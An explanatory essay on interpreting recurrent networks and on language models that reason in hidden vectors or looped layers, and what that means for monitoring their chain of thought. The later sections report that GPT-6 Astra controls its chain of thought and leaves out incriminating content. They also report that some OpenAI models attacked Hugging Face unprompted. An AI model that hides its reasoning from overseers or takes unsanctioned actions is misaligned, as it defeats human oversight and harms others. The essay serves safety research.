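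The trained network has only 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections. ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built network. It also didn't work out how much the approximations matter, though they matter more for the more complicated neurons. So the analysis gives a good algorithm for the task and explains part of the network, but it does not explain why the accuracy is 95.3 percent rather than 80 or 99.

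One reader of ARC's post has since fitted the activity of four neurons almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.992) using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the state moves along a spiral, with the angle encoding the position, and that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces the accuracy. When this second reader set every input except the two largest to zero, the network made no mistakes, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. These descriptions rely largely on patterns measured while the network ran, so they do not yet provide an accuracy figure deduced from the weights.

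The partial account still has some value by the standard used for symbolic descriptions so far. "This pair of neurons holds the running maximum" predicts what happens on new inputs and after an intervention on those neurons. To pass ARC's test, an explanation must account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes, but a person need not be able to read it. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be about as big as the networks and just as incomprehensible, with an algorithm to use them. An account can therefore fail this test and still be a useful symbolic description, and an explanation that passes may not provide one.

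### Progress since January 2026

ARC's challenge was to find a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling for the 432-parameter network. The challenge appears to still be open. The main advance since then has been on feedforward networks.

In May, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a way to estimate the average output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network) with random weights without running it. Starting from the input distribution, the method calculates the means, variances and some higher-order correlations of each layer's activations in turn. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often did worse in running time, which *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) attributes to operations that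 make up a small part of the arithmetic but take most of the time.

ARC expects random recurrent networks to be "much more difficult" than random feedforward ones because they share weights across steps. For example, suppose a linear network has one unit and two steps, with weights drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the steps have separate weights, the signal is multiplied by $w_1 w_2$, which averages 0. If they share a weight, it is multiplied by $w^2$, which averages 1 and is never negative. So an estimator can't treat each step as a fresh random draw. This effect is much weaker in a wide network, but ARC's concern is broader. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, so random ones may contain interesting structure that would be far less likely in random feedforward networks.

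The May method doesn't work for trained networks of either kind because it leaves out higher-order correlations, and training can make specific ones important. Matching sampling is also an open problem when a feedforward network's depth grows in proportion to its width, so depth causes difficulty even without recurrence. ARC's public contest, which closed in October, also used feedforward networks. The final round's networks were 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

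For trained networks, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as it enters the network, and pass this information to the estimator. In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. The post also points out that nobody can predict by analysis how often GPT-5.6 will solve problems from a simple random distribution, so the only way to find out is to run it.

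### Feedforward networks that resist explanation

AlgZoo is weak evidence that recurrence makes networks harder to explain. ARC says that all but the tiniest networks in the collection are a considerable challenge, and the collection includes transformers. Failures to explain the recurrent networks are better documented partly because ARC spent by far the most time on those networks.

Results from older puzzles are similar. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes two contests in which researchers had to recover the hidden rule behind a network's training labels. They succeeded with a small image classifier. The other network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn explained much of how it worked but did not find the rule. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability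 Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, they made a strong case that finding it was not tractable.

Approximation errors aren't specific to recurrence either. ARC describes work by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. Checking every possible input gave a tight bound but a very long proof. Shorter proofs had to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, so their bounds were looser. An estimate that approximated these interactions instead of bounding them came much closer to the true accuracy.

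A neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such mixed neurons has been superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead blames faults in the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents this explanation as a working hypothesis. If it is right, ordinary design choices can affect how readable a network is more than most people would expect adding or removing a loop to.

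Like the recurrent networks that learned to count, non-recurrent networks can solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes in the settings or starting weights led them to learn different algorithms for modular addition, sometimes several in parallel.

### How a loop can help

Recurrence may also make networks easier to explain, because every step uses the same weights. The induction proof for the running maximum therefore covers all ten steps, and would cover a thousand. In a feedforward network with separate weights for each layer, a researcher would have to check the argument at every layer.

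Recurrent networks also have fewer parameters to explain because they reuse the same weights at every step. If the 432-parameter network had separate weights for each of its ten steps, it would have 2,624 parameters. (It would need only nine recurrent matrices because the recurrent weights have no effect at the first step, when the state is zero.) The state is also the only link between steps, so a researcher knows where to intervene.

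The network that plays Sokoban is a good example of a recurrent network whose loop can be understood. Although it is much larger than anything in AlgZoo, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how it extends a route square by square, because it repeatedly uses the same small set of weights to do so.

Shared weights seem to help or hurt depending on how exactly a single step can be described. If the description is exact, as for the hand-built network, induction extends it to any sequence length. If it is only approximate, errors accumulate over repeated steps unless the network's dynamics correct them. The running maximum in the 432-parameter network is an intermediate case, because the proof is exact for the simplified weights but only approximate for the real ones.

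### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison would train both kinds of network on the same task. Riechers and colleagues came fairly close to this, and found belief states about equally easy to read in their recurrent networks and their transformer. In the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, however, methods for finding the important inputs did worse on LSTMs than on networks without recurrence. These results are compatible, because a state's contents can be easy to read even when it is hard to trace which input put them there.

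Most other comparisons mix several differences together. Researchers usually judge image classifiers by whether single neurons have a readable meaning, which is a far easier test than deducing the network's accuracy. By that standard, the 432-parameter network would already look partly explained. The tasks also differ, since the transformer in the proofs had to find the largest number, which is simpler than finding the position of the second-largest.

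Research effort is another confound, since most of the recent tools were developed for transformers. Two of the largest interpretability teams have also moved away from trying to fully explain any network. Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Complete explanations may therefore be lacking partly because few people are looking for them.

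The second-largest-number task would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train one set of networks with shared weights and another with separate weights at each step, choose pairs with equal accuracy, and compare how much computation a mechanistic estimate takes to reach a given error. Size would still be hard to control. With 16 neurons, the version with separate weights has about six times as many parameters. With six neurons it has 444, close to the original 432, but it might not learn the task as well, so researchers would need to test both sizes. If the shared-weight networks took more computation than the separate-weight networks of either size, and the gap grew with the length of the list, that would be good evidence that recurrence itself makes networks harder to explain.

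## Language models that reason in vectors instead of words

Most large language models are transformers, which don't pass a hidden state from one step to the next. They become recurrent in a looser sense when they write out their reasoning, because each token they produce becomes part of the next step's input. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, and AI companies use it to check what their models are doing. If a model passed vectors from step to step instead, those vectors would be much closer to a GRU's hidden state and about as hard to read. Researchers have built such models since 2024, and according to a news report in September 2026, one of OpenAI's leading models partly works this way.

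### Text as a discrete state

When a calculation needs more consecutive steps than a transformer's layers can perform, it has to pass through tokens. At each layer, a position can use vectors that earlier positions produced at the layer below, so information moves up one layer at a time. It can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through the token that the model outputs.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a measure, building on a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $n$ tokens, it is roughly

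$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 17\big)$$

A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of 8,600 operations, however much reasoning it writes out in that space. If it fed its vectors back for 50 steps instead, the depth would be about 50 times as large.

A token also carries much less information than a vector. Huginn, a model described below, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token holds at most 16 bits. Its vectors contain 5,280 numbers, which at 16 bits each have room for 84,480 bits. Writing a token works like rounding, so a small error in the vector usually disappears, but a larger one can produce the wrong token. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that each choice of token commits the model to a single path, which allows precise calculation but makes early mistakes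 more damaging. A vector could represent several options at once, much like a belief state.

### How credit reaches an intermediate step

Suppose a model has to work out 10 × 3 + 5 × 8. It writes 20 for the first product and so answers 60 instead of 70. The model drew the token "20" at random from a list, and a random draw has no slope, so the chain rule stops there. Reinforcement learning gets around this by scoring the whole output:

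$$\nabla_\theta E[R] = E\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the score and the $x_t$ are the sampled tokens. In this basic form, every token gets the same multiplier, so one bad score doesn't show that "20" was the mistake. Training has to work that out from many attempts, some of which contain "30". Worked solutions give each token its own target, but someone has to supply them. (Error still flows through attention to the vectors at earlier positions, as in the pre-caching experiments. It can't flow through the choice of a token.)

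Suppose the model passes on the first product as a number $h$ and answers $h + 40$. With the loss $(h + 40 - 70)^2$, the slope at $h = 20$ is −20, so one attempt shows that $h$ should be larger. Training the model this way is backpropagation through time again, with intermediate thoughts as the steps.

The direct signal could make learning more efficient, but it also removes a reason for the thoughts to stay in words. Tokens start out with human meanings because the model learned to predict human text, and reinforcement learning mostly searches among texts the model already tends to produce. Redwood Research worries that gradients sent through the thoughts would change them in ways people could not understand. In the example, a vector that leads the later layers to 70 works equally well whether or not it resembles the word "30".

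### Continuous thoughts

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). While the model is reasoning, the vector from its last layer at one position becomes the input at the next, without being converted to a token first. They call each of these vectors a continuous thought.

They trained GPT-2 in stages. At first it wrote out full solutions. At stage $k$, continuous thoughts replaced the first $k$ written steps, and the model had to predict the rest of the solution. With question $x$, written steps $s_1$ to $s_M$ and thoughts summed up in a vector $h_k$, the loss at that stage is

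$$-\log p_\theta(s_{k+1}, \ldots, s_M \mid h_k, x)$$

By the end, no written steps were left. This loss rewards a thought only for helping with what comes later, not for reproducing the step it replaced.

The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles about which category something belongs to.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
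|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| The stages without any thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On the maths problems, the vector thoughts clearly helped, though less than written reasoning did. Without the training stages, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. Gradients could reach every thought directly, but the model didn't learn useful thoughts until it was guided by written solutions. This suggests that a direct training signal is not enough.

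On ProsQA, the version without any thoughts did almost as well as the one that reasoned in vectors, so the result is weak evidence that the vectors helped. Hao and colleagues proposed a more ambitious explanation, that a thought holds several possible paths at once and the model gradually drops the bad ones. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability (0.33) to one branch after the first thought, then gave 0.87 to a different branch after the second.

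Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether the models needed their vector thoughts. They cut the reasoning short in Coconut and a similar method, CODI, using GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. On both sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. They also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in words or reason in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, reasoning in vectors and answering immediately scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other. On the maths problems, reasoning in vectors scored at most 5.9 points higher than answering immediately, and reasoning in words scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than reasoning in vectors.

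### Looping the layers

The other main design sends a vector through the same layers several times before the model outputs a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into vectors $e$, four core layers $R$ run repeatedly, and two final layers $C$ produce the probabilities $p$ for the next token:

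$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state $s_0$ is random noise, and $r$ is the number of loops. Four of the eight layers are looped, so 32 loops give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The recurrence runs through depth instead of time, because the loop normally restarts from noise for each new token.

During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32. The backward pass covered only the last eight, a method called truncated backpropagation, so the earlier loops improved mainly because they share weights with the later ones. Training was also delicate. In one failed attempt, the model learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted text equally well with one loop or 32.

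The successful model got none of the GSM8k problems right with one loop and about 42 percent with 32, under the more lenient grading. It also wrote out its steps on this test, so it was using words as well as loops. Early in training, it solved 10.2 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for a twin that passed through the core layers only once. The twin did far less computation per token, so this doesn't show that looping beats ordinary depth. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a fairer comparison from 2025, in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an unlooped one with the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

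Several designs from 2026 build on these two. *Bridging the Gap* combines them by refining a set of thought vectors over repeated loops instead of adding one thought after another. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) applies looped reasoning to writing code, and its ethics statement acknowledges that hidden thoughts may be harder to inspect or monitor. Loops are also expensive. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each one adds another full pass through the shared layers, and standard implementations store a separate set of attention records for every loop. (Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could share these records between loops with little loss.)

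The dynamical view may suit these models well. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many looped models each layer of the loop settles at its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle on every pass. Within a pass, the layers go through much the same stages of processing as an ordinary feedforward model. This suggests that some tools for ordinary transformers will also work on looped models, although identifying the fixed point where a computation ends doesn't explain how it got there.

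### Which released models use this

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that several research groups have released looped models with between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters, including Huginn and the Ouro family. The number of loops hasn't grown steadily. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an AI-written literature summary that lists four loops for Ouro and two for Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. The post's author had not read most of the papers it summarizes.

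The most important case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early September, The Information reported that Astra uses looped layers. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.) OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

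Astra turned out to be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The cause is unclear. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with extra depth being a significant factor. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found several causes of reduced monitorability. Some architectural changes and better text prediction both improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text, and looping is only part of the reason.

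### Decoding the thoughts

The simplest way to read a continuous thought is to apply the model's own output layer, as if the thought were about to become a token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this on a large scale. One of their problems was to find the total time someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the top tokens for successive thoughts included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and their sum.

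To check this systematically, the researchers took the ten most likely tokens for each thought and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution, with every number appearing before the result that depends on it. When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a correct solution in 65 to 93 percent of the problems the models had solved. It found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply finding any solution it looked for. The search also used the model's own map from vectors to words, which makes the match more informative than if the researchers had fitted a flexible map themselves.

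Without the numbers from the question, though, the success rate fell to 65 percent for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and to between 8 and 17 percent for the other three models. Those models mostly stored the results of steps and not the numbers that went into them.

A monitor wouldn't know the correct solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the steps without it. For each thought, they guessed a calculation that would give the decoded number. They tested each guess three times by changing one number in the question and checking whether the decoded number changed as expected. For example, if 30 came from 10 × 3, changing the three crosswords in the question to five should change it to 50.

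| Tests that every step had to pass | Correct answers with a verified chain of steps |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 67% |

These figures are for the GPT-2 version of Coconut. The larger Llama version did up to 49 points worse, and all the models had fewer verifiable chains when their answers were wrong. This is a problem for monitoring because mistakes are often the most important cases to understand.

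Changing the question alters the input rather than intervening on the state, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the decoded steps. A stronger test would keep the original question but replace the thought that decodes to 30 with the one from the altered problem that decodes to 50. If the model relies on that thought, its answer should change from 70 to 90. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, since later layers still have access to the question and may calculate 30 again. The looped model described earlier could repair itself in a similar way, restoring a concept after researchers had removed it.

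### The case for text and the case against relying on it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Linch (2026) explains in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* that text is appealing partly because weaker models can read it too, so developers can use a model they trust to check one they don't.

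Hashim recounts that monitoring also helped OpenAI catch misaligned behaviour during training in 2025. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

The usual reply is that written reasoning is often unfaithful. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite several studies in which the written steps did not match the process behind the answer, and their own results suggest that vectors can be less mysterious than people feared. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates text that lacks the necessary information from text that contains it but is hard to read, and treats the first problem as especially serious. This distinction favours vectors, because a vector that the model uses must contain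 the information it passes on, so the problem is how to read it.

This reply seems too optimistic at present. Unfaithful text can still reveal misbehaviour, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe themselves point out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also found that developers can improve monitorability by training for it directly, even in models where it had declined. The decoding results also come from small models that learned to reason in vectors by imitating written solutions to school maths problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that decoding may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during their original training, as Huginn did.

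### What would change each side's mind

Some people who want to keep reasoning in text would still accept some reasoning in vectors. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) allows for a second model that translates hidden reasoning into text a monitor can read. It also calls for evidence that a model can't cause a catastrophe using only the computation it does between tokens.

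How concerning looped models are depends largely on how easily their depth can be increased. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops in Astra after training, and whether its ability to reason without words had jumped above the trend. Greenblatt would be much less concerned if Astra used only a few loops and gained little from more. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argues that a limit on depth gives little protection unless it is very low, and that a depth in the hundreds is already too much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which quotes both, argues that a looped model should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary model of the same depth. That seems right, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's concern, because developers can't double an ordinary model's layers after training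 by changing a setting.

Those who put their hopes in decoding should change their minds if it fails on models like Huginn and Ouro when those models clearly benefit from their loops, or if swapping decoded thoughts doesn't change the answers. Both sides could learn from a test in which one monitor reads text, another reads decoded vectors, and each checks for the same planted misbehaviour. The models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer in either form would be a convenient starting point, although they can do little besides simple maths and logic.

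Results of this kind would not satisfy Mickens (2026), who argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that a model computes with vectors whether or not it writes words. Both its text and any concepts decoded from its activations can therefore misrepresent what it is doing. Mickens would still monitor both, but would put beneath that monitoring a layer of protection that doesn't depend on reading the model. One example is taint tracking, which follows data produced by the model through a computer system and enforces preset rules about what that data may never affect.
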